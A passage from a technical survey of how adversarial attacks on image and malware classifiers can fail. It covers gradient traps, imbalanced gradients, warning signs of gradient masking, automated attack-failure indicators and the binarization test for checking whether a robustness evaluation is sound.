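An attack can also follow its gradient and raise the loss as intended without changing the predicted label. Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this a gradient trap. They ran PGD on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and found that some failed attacks raised the cross-entropy loss as much as successful ones. In the ten failures with the largest increases, the true class lost probability, but the gain was spread over several wrong classes and none of them became the most probable class.

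For example, if the true class has a probability of 30% and the other nine have about 8% each, the model classifies the input correctly with a loss of 1.20. If the true class has 45% and one wrong class has 50%, the model misclassifies the input even though the loss is only 0.80.

A three-class classifier from their paper shows that this is a fault of the loss and not of the search. Its logits are

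$$z_0 = 0.2x_0 + 0.8x_1, \qquad z_1 = 0.9x_0 + 0.4x_1, \qquad z_2 = 0.3x_0 + 0.9x_1.$$

The point $(-0.5, 0.4)$ belongs to class 0. With a budget of 0.1, the highest loss in the box around it is 0.978, at the corner $(-0.4, 0.3)$, where the classifier is still right. At $(-0.4, 0.5)$ the loss is lower, 0.967, but the classifier predicts class 2. An attack that perfectly maximised the cross-entropy would therefore make this vulnerable input look robust.

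Maximising the highest wrong logit minus the true one avoids the problem, because the point where that difference is largest is an adversarial example if one exists. Here the gradient of the difference is $(0.1, 0.1)$, which leads to the correct corner. With only two classes, the cross-entropy always increases with this difference, so the problem can arise only with three or more. Some of the failures that Xia and colleagues saw may instead have come from their step size of ε/T, which is often too small.

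### Imbalanced gradients

The logit difference also has a weakness, which *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes. One part of its gradient raises the logit of a wrong class, and the other lowers that of the true class. If the two parts point in opposite directions, the larger one determines the attack's direction, which may be the wrong one.

In a simple example, the input is a single value $x$, which starts at 0 and which the attacker can move by up to 2. The wrong class has the logit $-x$. The true class has the logit $1 - 3x$ between −0.2 and 0.2, and stays constant outside that range, at 1.6 on the left and 0.4 on the right. At the start, the wrong logit minus the true logit has a slope of −1 + 3 = 2, so an attack that increases this difference moves right. It gets stuck near 0.2, where the true class still leads by 0.6. At −2, the wrong class would win by 2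 to 1.6. An attack that only raised the wrong logit would go left and succeed.

Ma and colleagues turned this into an attack that first optimizes one of the two logits alone, alternating which one between restarts, and then optimizes the full difference. They tested it on 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. On six of them, it brought accuracy more than two points lower than the best of four other untargeted attacks did. The table gives some of the results.

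| Training method | PGD | Split-margin attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.1% | 45.1% | 36.5% |
| Feature scattering | 69.4% | 42.2% | 36.7% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.2% | 39.4% | 36.6% |
| TRADES | 55.0% | 52.7% | 52.5% |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.3% | 44.7% | 44.5% |

The first three methods have the highest accuracy under PGD and the lowest under AutoAttack. Splitting the margin does not explain the whole difference between the first two columns, because the new attack also began with larger steps, 16/255 compared with 0.8/255 for PGD. Croce and Hein had found that longer steps alone lowered accuracy by ten points on the feature-scattering network. However, Ma and colleagues also ran 20-step PGD with equal step sizes on four imbalanced networks, and raising only the wrong logit was still a stronger attack than using the full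 margin.

AutoAttack avoids most of the problem by targeting different wrong classes. When Ma and colleagues replaced two of its four attacks with their own, the results changed by at most 0.4 points.

They suspect that a common cause is label smoothing, which trains a network to give the true class less than full probability and to share the rest equally among the others. It tends to flatten the wrong classes' logits around each image, so the true logit dominates the gradient. Adding it to ordinary training raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 10.86%, but accuracy under the split-margin attack stayed at 0%. With adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose from 45.32% to 51.15%, while accuracy under the split-margin attack fell from 44.70% to 44.54%. Label smoothing is routine in many training recipes, so a network can acquire this fault even if nobody meant to add a defence.

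## Which checks reveal that the attack is at fault?

An evaluator can often tell that an attack is failing without knowing why. Some attackers can do everything that others can, so they should never do worse. When they do, they have missed adversarial examples that exist. Athalye and colleagues drew up five warning signs of this kind:

- A single gradient step breaks more images than an iterative attack. The iterative attack can take the same step and then continue, so it should do at least as well. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a local peak of the loss.
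- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack. An attacker who has the weights can ignore them and run the black-box attack. Thermometer encoding showed this sign.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not reach 100% success. Without a limit, the attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so any failure comes from the search.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 or more random points within the budget. If blind guessing succeeds, a search with a useful gradient should succeed too.
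- A larger budget does not increase success. The larger budget permits every change that the smaller one does.

Some robustness claims cannot be true, regardless of the attack used. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, they can turn every image the same grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Carlini and colleagues give a similar limit for handwritten digits under the ℓ2 norm. The median distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so a median robustness above 9 is not feasible.

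### Diagnosing a suspicious set of results

Suppose a team reports these invented results for a ten-class image classifier with 90% accuracy on unaltered images.

| Attack | Budget | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 8/255 | 61% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 8/255 | 74% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 16/255 | 73% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 128/255 | 52% |
| Transfer attack | 8/255 | 78% |
| 100,000 random points per image | 8/255 | 88% |

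Three of the signs that the attack is at fault are present. The single-step attack lowers accuracy by 13 points more than PGD does. Doubling the budget lowers accuracy by only one point. At 128/255 the attacker can make every image grey, so accuracy should be about 10%, but under PGD it is still 52%. Whatever the cause, the robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most 61%.

The easiest explanation to test is that PGD cannot move far enough. If its steps were 0.05/255, a hundred of them would cover only 5/255. That could produce all three signs without gradient masking, because the single step moves further and PGD gains little from a larger budget it cannot cross. A random start in a larger box also adds more noise, which might explain the drop to 52%. The team can rerun PGD with the step size raised to 1/255. If accuracy falls well below 61%, the settings were at fault.

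If an attack fails, evaluators should plot the loss at each step. A loss that never changes suggests that the gradient is zero, because of a saturated softmax or a non-differentiable component such as rounding. A loss that jumps up and down suggests randomness or a jagged loss surface, and averaging the gradients may help. If the loss rises smoothly and levels off but the predicted label stays the same, the attack may need a different loss or more starting points.

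Two of the signs are absent, which is only weak evidence that PGD is working properly. The transfer attack did worse than PGD, but it may be a weak attack, and random sampling rarely finds adversarial examples for an image with thousands of pixel values.

### The 2019 guidelines

Carlini and colleagues expanded these signs into a longer checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They included each item because they knew of several flawed evaluations that it would have exposed.

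Some checks clarify the robustness claim. The designers should state a threat model and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. They may keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if they can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the model. Fresh random numbers for each input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

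The most important requirement is to attack the complete defence with an attack designed for it. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) explains why, using the example of a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places. An attacker decodes it by shifting back by 13. Changing the shift to 14 stops that attack but makes the cipher no safer. Carlini counted more than 200 papers on defences, and well over half already had a defence that withstood existing attacks, so another such defence was not an advance.

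To check whether the search has finished, the evaluator doubles the number of steps. If the attack then makes the model misclassify more images, the original number was too small. An unchanged result doesn't prove that the search has finished, because a search stuck in a loop may also find nothing new with more steps.

A plot of accuracy against budget covers two of the warning signs. Accuracy should never rise as the budget grows, and the plot should extend to a budget at which accuracy reaches zero. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change, such as Carlini and Wagner's, gives the whole curve in one run, because the evaluator only has to sort the images by the size of the change. PGD needs a separate run for each budget, but with a binary search on each image, seven runs are enough to find the smallest successful budget among the whole-number multiples of 1/255 up to 128/255.

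Removing parts of the defence one at a time helps to locate a fault in the attack. If the defence is random, the evaluator first fixes the random choices. If the attack still fails, it is probably broken, and the evaluator should repair it before gradually restoring the randomness. Many defences also contain parts that are not meant to protect the model, such as those that compensate for a side effect of the protection. The evaluator can remove the protective parts and attack what remains. If the remaining model still looks robust, the non-protective parts are interfering with the attack.

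*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plots the defended model's loss around an image and shows an extremely spiky surface. Fixing the random preprocessing made the surface much smoother, but a significant local minimum remained, so randomness was only part of the problem. The paper concludes that this plot and one other existing test would have given strong evidence against the defence's original evaluation.

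The guidelines also recommend that designers release their code and trained models. For their 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them.

### Attacks that use no gradient

A gradient-free attack is the most direct check for masking because it does not use gradients computed through the model. Carlini and colleagues suggest ZOO, SPSA, NES and the Boundary Attack. The first three estimate gradients from the model's scores. The Boundary Attack, which follows the boundary between right and wrong labels as Brendel and colleagues' attack does, needs only the predicted label. It takes many more queries, but a defence is less likely to block it by accident. For example, rounding the scores can stop the other three attacks.

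Transfer attacks are another way to check whether the original attack is at fault. The substitute model should be as similar to the target as possible, so the undefended version of the target is a good first choice. Examples that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence, or that fool several substitutes at once, transfer better.

Both kinds of check can themselves fail. Carlini and colleagues warn that most gradient-free attacks fail against randomised models, and SPSA has many settings that are hard to tune.

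*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* used SPSA as a check on a family of models that are not neural networks. A kernel machine classifies an input by its similarity to each training example. Laplacian and Gaussian kernels are two ways of measuring that similarity. A random feature classifier approximates a kernel machine with less computation by adding up tens of thousands of waves with random frequencies.

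SPSA works like the finite-difference attack on k-winners-take-all, except that every entry of its random vector Δ is +1 or −1:

$$\hat g = \frac{L(x + \alpha\Delta,\, y) - L(x - \alpha\Delta,\, y)}{2\alpha}\, \Delta.$$

The study averaged 16 such estimates for most models, with α no larger than 0.001, and used the average in place of the true gradient. The table shows the accuracy remaining at a perturbation budget of 8/255. KMNIST consists of handwritten Japanese characters.

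| Model and data | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| Laplacian kernel machine, KMNIST | 86.67% | 89.73% |
| Laplacian random features, KMNIST | 84.62% | 30.12% |
| Gaussian random features, Fashion-MNIST | 42.91% | 49.19% |
| Gaussian support vector machine, Fashion-MNIST | 50.67% | 77.25% |

Under PGD alone, the Laplacian kernel machine and its random-feature approximation look almost equally robust, but SPSA shows that the approximation is far less robust. The approximation's accuracy under PGD also fell suspiciously slowly as the perturbation budget grew. At 32/255 it was still 75.82%, compared with 35.47% for the exact machine.

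The study blames the frequencies. The Laplacian kernel calls for a distribution that occasionally produces enormous ones, and PGD recovers poorly from the uninformative gradients that result. A single wave shows how this can happen. The slope of $\cos(\omega x)$ is $-\omega \sin(\omega x)$, so a few very fast waves can dominate the gradient while contributing little to the output. A finite difference gives

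$$\frac{\cos(\omega(x+\alpha)) - \cos(\omega(x-\alpha))}{2\alpha} = -\frac{\sin(\omega\alpha)}{\alpha}\,\sin(\omega x),$$

whose size never exceeds 1/α. With α = 0.001, a wave of frequency 100 keeps almost its full slope, while one of frequency 100,000 is cut to at most 1% of its maximum slope. The study does not claim to have fully explained the effect.

Its conclusion that the other models have no masking is less well supported. SPSA is a weak attack here because it averages over only 16 random directions, while the images have 784 pixels. If the loss were linear, its gradient estimate would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.14 to the true gradient. At 20/255 on Fashion-MNIST, SPSA left the Gaussian support vector machine with 50.23% accuracy, while PGD left 8.29%. The check would have missed a fault that raised the PGD figure to 45%. Averaging over more directions would make the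 check stricter.

### Counting the worst case for each image

After several attacks, an evaluator can report the accuracy under the most successful one, or the share of images that survive all of them. Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues both recommend the second. Let $c_a(x)$ be 1 if the model is still right about image $x$ after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. For $n$ images,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \min_a c_a(x) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_x c_a(x).$$

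An invented example with five images shows how large the difference can be.

| Image | PGD | Gradient-free attack | Transfer attack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 2 | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 4 | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | right | right | right | right |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 80% | 20% |

The best single attack leaves 60% of the images correctly classified, but only 20% are still correctly classified under all three attacks. An attacker may choose a different attack for each image, so 20% is the relevant figure. Carlini and colleagues say the two figures are often very close in practice.

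The rows also show that the gradient-free attack broke images 1 and 3, which PGD missed. Comparing averages would not reveal this, because both attacks leave the same accuracy. A working white-box attack should miss very few images that a gradient-free attack breaks, and an evaluator should find out what the missed images have in common.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect that some useless defences would satisfy every item, and they point out that some of the strongest, including Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, do not satisfy them all. They compiled the list from past mistakes and expected future ones to be different.

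Athalye and colleagues also cautioned that the five warning signs might not cover every case of masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a trend of treating the signs as a sufficient test, so that a defence with none of them counted as free of obfuscated gradients. The paper studies defences that inject random noise into the network and presents a counterexample in which the test does not settle whether the robustness comes mainly from obfuscation.

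*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that a checklist mostly gives yes-or-no answers and does not explain what has happened to the loss surface. It proposes graded measures of gradient masking and suggests they could be used much as validation accuracy is used to monitor overfitting.

### Six indicators that software can compute

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers mostly neglected the guidelines because they are hard to apply systematically. It describes six ways a gradient-based attack can fail and gives an indicator for each that a program can compute.

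| Failure | When the indicator fires | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | BPDA, or a loss computed from the logits |
| Stochastic gradients | The loss varies strongly between neighbouring points | Averaging over random draws or noise |
| Implementation error | The last point is not adversarial, but an earlier one was | Return the best point |
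| Attack has not converged | The loss is still improving at the end | More steps or longer ones |
| Attack not adapted to the defence | The attack fools a substitute but not the real model | A loss and a substitute that include every component |
| Misclassification out of reach | An attack with an unlimited budget fails | A different loss |

Two of the indicators need a threshold. The indicator for stochastic gradients compares the loss $L_0$ at an image with the losses $L_1, \dots, L_s$ at $s = 100$ random points within a Euclidean distance of 0.001:

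$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\; 1\right).$$

The check fires if $V$ is at least 10%. For example, if the loss is 0.50 at the image and typically 0.42 or 0.58 at its neighbours, $V$ is 16%. The average $V$ was 0.06% for an adversarially trained network, 41% for k-winners-take-all and 100% for a defence that transforms its input at random.

The indicator for convergence follows the best loss found so far. Pintor and colleagues write the loss so that the attacker wants to lower it. If $\hat L^{(i)}$ is the lowest value up to step $i$ of $n$, then

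$$D(x) = \frac{\big|\hat L^{(n)} - \hat L^{(n-k)}\big|}{\max_i \hat L^{(i)} - \min_i \hat L^{(i)}}, \qquad k = 10.$$

$D$ is the share of the total improvement that came in the last ten steps, and the indicator fires when it reaches 1%. Suppose an attack lowers the loss from 2.0 to 0.4. If the loss was still 0.5 ten steps before the end, $D$ is 0.1/1.6, or about 6%, and the attack needs more steps. If the loss was already 0.41, $D$ is about 0.6% and the indicator does not fire. In a ten-step attack, the last ten steps are the whole attack, so the indicator fires whenever the loss has improved at all.

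Pintor and colleagues chose low thresholds because they consider a missed fault much worse than a false alarm. Any threshold for $V$ between 10% and 30% would have separated their models. But they set both thresholds on the same nine models they used to demonstrate the method, so the error rates on unfamiliar defences are unknown. $V$ also depends on the size of $L_0$, so when the loss at the image is close to zero, a harmless absolute difference can become a large relative one.

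The order of the checks saves computing time. The evaluator tests ten images for unusable or unstable gradients before running the attack, since either fault would make the full run worthless. After the attack, the evaluator checks for discarded successes, incomplete convergence and failed transfer, fixes any fault found, and repeats the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails and no indicator has detected a fault, the evaluator runs it on ten images with an unlimited budget.

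### Libraries that returned the wrong point

Pintor and colleagues discovered an implementation error that affected many evaluations. PGD returned the last point of its search, even when the model classified that point correctly and had misclassified an earlier one. The error was in the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks: CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6.

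PGD can alternate between two points when its steps are too long. If only one of them fools the model, the library might return an adversarial example after 99 steps and a harmless image after 100. This rarely matters on a smooth loss, where the last point is usually close to the best, but it matters a lot on a jagged one. In the original attacks, PGD found and discarded an adversarial example for 23% of the images against k-winners-take-all and 33% against the random input transformations.

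AutoAttack had a related fault. When it found no adversarial example, it returned the original image, which is useless for testing whether the attack transfers to another model.

The fix is a few lines of code that save the best point the attack finds. If the defence is randomised, however, an early success may be due to chance, so the evaluator should test the saved image again with new random draws.

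### Seven defences and six benchmark models

Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluations of seven defences on 100 images each and then applied the repairs.

| Defence | Original attack | Indicators that fired | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | Zero gradient, unlimited attack fails | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | Unstable loss, discarded success, not converged, unlimited attack fails | 9% |
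| Random input transformations | 32% | Unstable loss, discarded success, not converged | 0% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48% | Not converged, unlimited attack fails | 0% |
| Detector based on local changes in the prediction | 77% | Not converged, unlimited attack fails | 1% |
| JPEG compression with a gradient-distorting output layer | 74% | No gradient, failed transfer | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | Not converged, unlimited attack fails | 3% |

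As controls, they attacked an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. PGD left 0% and 48% accuracy, and no indicator fired.

The first six defences were a test with known answers, since others had already shown that the original evaluations of these defences were wrong. Deep neural rejection, which some of the same researchers had designed, is more interesting because nobody had broken it before. It adds an extra class for suspicious inputs. Its original evaluation used a version of PGD that multiplied the step size by the raw gradient instead of its sign, so the steps became tiny wherever the gradient was small. Some searches also got trapped in the rejection class. The repaired attack ran for longer and avoided that class.

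The repaired attack on k-winners-take-all left 9% robust accuracy, and two indicators still signalled a problem with the attack. These warnings were correct, because Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of such networks to almost 0% by using ten times as many noisy copies per step.

Pintor and colleagues then ran two versions of Auto-PGD on six published models that had not been broken, five of them from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. The models kept between 47% and 90% accuracy at 8/255. With an unlimited budget, the attack failed on two to five of the ten images tested for five of the models, and on all ten for the sixth, which had kept 90% accuracy. They call all six evaluations unreliable.

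That verdict is stronger than the evidence supports. They did not produce a repaired attack for any of these models, so they did not lower any of the measured accuracies. An attack that fails when it may change every pixel completely can still work well within 8/255. The result is a good reason to try other losses on these models, especially the sixth, but it does not show that the published accuracies are too high.

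### Malware and speech

The indicators also apply outside image recognition. MalConv is a neural network that detects malicious Windows programs from their raw bytes. An attack that alters a program's structure without changing what it does left the detector with 26% accuracy on 100 malicious programs. The indicator for unusable gradients fired because of a sigmoid at the network's output. On 12% of the programs, the attack had found successful changes but discarded them, and an unlimited attack failed on three of ten programs. Pintor and colleagues recommend two repairs but do not report the detector's accuracy after making them. They also had to adapt the test for unstable loss because byte values have no natural distance between them.

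In the other two tests, no indicator fired. A linear detector of malicious Android apps had 58% accuracy when the attacker could add 5 objects to an app and 0% when the attacker could add 25. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so little can go wrong with the attack. The accuracy of a network that recognises four spoken words fell from 99% to 0%.

### What the checks miss

Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs but does not prove that a program has none. Even if no indicator fires, a stronger attack may still exist.

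A plainly vulnerable input can pass all six checks, as Xia and colleagues' three-class classifier shows, because maximising the cross-entropy leads to the wrong corner. When PGD starts at $(-0.5, 0.4)$ with a budget of 0.1, the gradient is not zero and the loss is smooth. PGD converges to the corner $(-0.4, 0.3)$, passes no adversarial example on the way, and uses no substitute model. With an unlimited budget, it continues in the same direction until the classifier predicts class 1, so that check finds no fault either. Yet one-eighth of the permitted square consists of adversarial examples. Random sampling would find them quickly in two dimensions, but it helps little with thousands of pixels.

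A single indicator can also fail to detect a fault because the fault is so severe. In defensive distillation, the loss was so flat that both $V$ and $D$ were exactly zero, which made it look stable and converged. Only the checks for a zero gradient and an unlimited budget revealed the problem.

The five warning signs are similarly limited because they only compare attacks with one another. If every attack is weak, the results can still be consistent. On k-winners-take-all, the transfer attack did less damage than PGD, as expected, yet a better attack broke the network completely. Carlini and colleagues therefore also recommend trying any new attack on a model known to be vulnerable.

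### Do defence papers run the checks?

Many papers now run some of these checks, but often to rule out gradient masking rather than to look for it. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) has a section of sanity checks based on the warning signs. The defended network kept between 82% and 92% accuracy under transfer attacks, which was higher than its accuracy under white-box attacks, and the paper takes this as evidence that there is no masking. But a weak transfer attack would give the same result against a masked network.

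Kang and Baek relied on the same argument for their spiking object detector. They left query-based attacks and the full AutoAttack suite to future work, although these tests are more informative.

The kernel-machine study did better. It ran a gradient-free attack on nearly every type of model it compared, reported the result that was unfavorable to one of them, and warned readers not to take that model's accuracy under PGD at face value.

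Re-evaluation by outsiders remains important because designers check their own work unevenly. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that for every ten papers proposing new defences, one re-evaluated earlier ones. In April 2026, *Auto-ART* still listed gradient masking as an open problem because no single procedure covers deterministic, randomised and multimodal models as well as AI agents.

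## Can an attack be tested on a model known to be vulnerable?

Carlini and colleagues advise trying a new attack on an ordinary, vulnerable network, but this helps only a little because an attack that works there may still fail on the defence under study. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore make a vulnerable copy of the defence, altered so that every test image has at least one adversarial example within the perturbation budget, and run the original attack on it. If the attack misses these examples, its failure on the real defence is weak evidence that the defence is robust.

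They compare a defence paper to a mathematical proof. A reader can reject a proof by pointing to a wrong line, without disproving the theorem, but critics of a defence have usually had to break it, which takes far more work. A failed test is like a wrong line in a proof, because it shows that the evaluation gives no reason to believe the defence is robust, even though it may be.

### Building the vulnerable copy

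Most classifiers consist of a feature extractor $f^*$, which is every layer except the last, and a linear readout that turns the features into logits. The binarization test keeps the extractor, along with anything in it that disturbs gradients, and replaces the readout with a new one that has only two classes. For each test image $x$, the evaluator does the following:

1. Draw random inner points at a distance of less than ξε from $x$, where ξ is below 1, and add $x$ itself.
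2. Draw one or more boundary points at a distance of exactly ε.
3. Run all the points through $f^*$ and train a linear readout on the features, with class 0 for the inner points and class 1 for the boundary points. Skip the image if the readout cannot separate them perfectly.
4. Rescale the readout's weights so that its logits cover the same range as those of the original classifier.
5. Run the original attack from $x$ and record whether it finds a point within the budget that the new classifier puts in class 1.
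6. Try about as many random points as the attack used queries, and record whether any of them succeeds.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. Any permitted point in class 1 counts as a success, so the attack doesn't have to find the planted point.

The rescaling in step 4 preserves one known fault, in which huge logits make the gradient round to zero. If the attack fails on the original model for this reason, the attack should fail on the copy too. A new readout with small logits would hide the problem.

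A linear readout can perfectly separate a single boundary point from the inner points whenever the boundary point's features lie outside the convex hull of the inner points' features, which is the smallest convex region that contains them all. This is usually true with hundreds of features. Zimmermann and colleagues had to skip only a few images, all for one randomised defence.

Suppose the extractor passes two inputs through unchanged, the image is $(0.6, 0.4)$ and ε is 0.1. The evaluator plants the corner $(0.7, 0.5)$, and the trained readout adds the two inputs, so the image scores 1.0 and the corner 1.2. If the highest-scoring inner point gets 1.15, any threshold between 1.15 and 1.2 separates the corner from the image and the inner points. The gradient points towards the corner from everywhere, and PGD with sensible settings reaches it. Ten steps of 0.005 from the image end at $(0.65,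 0.45)$, where the score of 1.1 is below the threshold, so an attack with these settings fails the test.

### Setting the difficulty

The threshold's position has a large effect on how hard the test is. Let $s_{\text{in}}$ be the highest score of any inner point and $s_{\text{b}}$ the score of the planted point. The evaluator places the threshold at

$$\tau = s_{\text{in}} + \kappa\,(s_{\text{b}} - s_{\text{in}}), \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1.$$

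In the example, κ = 0.5 gives a threshold of 1.175. The adversarial examples fill a small triangle at the corner, 0.8% of the permitted square, and at least one of 400 uniformly random points would land in it 96% of the time, so passing this test would show almost nothing about an attack. With κ = 0.999, the triangle shrinks to about one part in 32 million. 400 random points would then succeed only about once in 80,000 tries, while PGD reaches the corner just as easily as before.

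Adding inner points also makes the test harder, because the readout must assign more of the box to class 0, while adding boundary points makes it easier, because it adds adversarial examples.

Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 CIFAR-10 images, κ = 0.999 and, for most defences, 999 inner points and one boundary point. They drew the boundary points from the corners of the ℓ∞ box, which made the test even harder. The gap between inner and boundary points was 5% of the budget, so ξ was 0.95. (The paper's appendix appears to swap ξ with η, the main text's symbol for a distance outside the budget.) An attack passed if it scored at least 0.95. The random search tried 400 points per image, half of them corners.

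They show the effect of κ on the restricted-hidden-space defence, which Mustafa and colleagues proposed in 2019. The original PGD attack had left this defence with 32.32% accuracy. Auto-PGD left it with 8.16%, and FAB, an attack by Croce and Hein that looks for the smallest change that fools the model, left it with 0.71%. As κ increased, random search, PGD and Auto-PGD succeeded less often on the vulnerable copy, while FAB still succeeded every time. On this defence, a hard enough test could therefore distinguish FAB from the weaker attacks.

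A test can also be too hard. Even a good attack may fail if the planted adversarial example is harder to find than those of the real defence. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. If the attack never reaches that success rate, it fails the test. If it does, it should score well above random search at the same setting.

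This procedure lets the evaluator adjust the test until the attack passes. The comparison with random search is the only safeguard, and Zimmermann and colleagues do not say how large the difference must be. A reader therefore needs both scores and the settings to judge a reported pass.

### Defences that reject suspicious inputs

Some defences add a detector that rejects inputs it classifies as adversarial. An attack on such a defence must both change the label and avoid detection. For these defences, Zimmermann and colleagues use two versions of the test and leave the detector unchanged.

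In the regular version, the evaluator redraws each boundary point until the detector accepts it. This guarantees that an undetected adversarial example exists. Some attacks also need a harmless image of another class to imitate, so the evaluator adds reference points outside the budget, at a distance of 1.75ε. The detector must accept these too, and the readout must put them in class 1.

The regular version alone is not enough, because designers tune a detector for the original classification problem and it may reject very little on the new one. If it rejects 5% of the points that fool the new classifier, an attack that ignores the detector can still score 0.95. In the inverted version, the planted point is one that the detector flags, and the attack must find an input that both changes the label and is flagged. The same attack would score about 0.05 on this version.

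An attack that always triggers the detector would do well on the inverted version and fail the regular one. Only an attack that can trigger or avoid the detector as needed should pass both, so Zimmermann and colleagues use the lower of the two scores.

### Eleven failures in thirteen

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the original evaluations of thirteen defences, all with an ℓ∞ budget, and then an improved attack on each. Others had already broken eleven of the defences. The table shows the reported outcomes for each pair of attacks.

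| Defence | Original attack | Improved attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | Fail | Pass |
| Thermometer encoding | Fail | Pass |
| Error-correcting codes | Fail | Pass |
| Nearest class prototype | Fail | Pass |
| Training on a teacher's saliency maps | Fail | Pass |
| Detector based on a statistical test of confidence | Fail | Pass |
| ML-LOO, a detector based on pixel importance | Fail | Pass |
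| Restricted hidden space | Fail | Fail |
| Mixup inference, which blends the input with other images | Fail | Fail |
| Adversarial interpolation | Fail | Fail |
| Honeypot detector | Fail | Fail |
| Feature scattering | Pass | Pass |
| EMPIR, an ensemble of networks | Pass | Pass |

Eleven of the thirteen original evaluations failed the test. The stronger attacks passed it for only seven of these eleven defences, although the paper's abstract says that they pass.

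Two of the defences needed a different readout. The error-correcting-code defence uses several readouts, so the copy does too. The prototype defence compares features with a fixed vector for each class, and the copy uses two of those vectors. Zimmermann and colleagues expect that evaluators could adapt the test to nearest-neighbour classifiers, but adapting it may be impossible for classifiers built from generative models.

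The test takes a fair amount of compute because every image needs its own readout and its own attack. The whole study took about 2,500 GPU-hours.

### A defence attacked with the wrong statistics

Nobody had yet broken two of the thirteen defences. One was a fast training method that *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (Sarkar, Gali and colleagues, 2021) proposed as a replacement for adversarial training. A network learns to match an adversarially trained teacher's saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the score of the true class. Training then narrows the set of pixels that should influence the loss to the teacher's top 90%, then 80%, and so on down to 50%. The idea is that an attacker with fewer useful pixels can do less damage.

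On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Sarkar and colleagues reported 59.59% accuracy under 20-step PGD, while a network with standard adversarial training reached 45.90%. Their method needed 6 hours of training instead of 30. The usual checks looked reassuring. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy only to 58.04%, and random restarts changed it by about 0.02 points. A single gradient step lowered accuracy less than PGD did, as expected. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 54.71%.

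The original attack scored 0.04 on the binarization test, which means that it found an adversarial example for about 20 of the 512 images. Zimmermann and colleagues then looked at the code and found that the evaluation had not frozen the batch-normalisation statistics. Batch normalisation rescales each value $z$ inside a network to

$$\hat z = \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

During training, the mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the current batch of images. At test time, the network should use fixed averages saved from training. If the statistics are not frozen, the network changes during the attack.

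For example, suppose a value is 2.0 for one image, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the normalised value is 1.0. An attack then lowers the value by 0.5 for every image in the batch. With frozen statistics, the normalised value falls to 0, but with batch statistics the mean also falls by 0.5, so the normalised value stays at 1.0 and the attack appears to have had no effect.

Zimmermann and colleagues froze the statistics and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack's test score rose to 1.0, and the defence's accuracy dropped from 60.15% to 1% or less. (They give 60.15% as the originally reported figure, but Sarkar and colleagues' own table has 59.59%.) They made both changes at once, so the result does not show how much each contributed. But Sarkar and colleagues had already tried 100 steps with little effect, which suggests that the unfrozen statistics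 were the main problem.

The AutoAttack result had also been far too high, presumably because that attack ran on the same faulty set-up. A task with a guaranteed solution exposed the fault, which more steps, more restarts and a stronger attack could not do because they all shared the faulty code.

### An attack that ignored the detector

The other unbroken defence was a detector that Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, based on how much each pixel matters to a prediction. They measure this by setting one pixel at a time to zero. If $c$ is the predicted class and $x_{(i)}$ is the image without pixel $i$, the pixel's importance is

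$$\phi(x)_i = f(x)_c - f(x_{(i)})_c.$$

Yang and colleagues observed that these values are more spread out for adversarial examples than for ordinary images. They suggest that attacks tend to push an image into an unstable region, where small changes have large effects on the output. The detector measures the spread with the interquartile range, the difference between the 75th and 25th percentiles. An attacker can evade this basic version by making the wrong prediction very confident, so the full version also measures the spread for units in the middle layers and combines the results.

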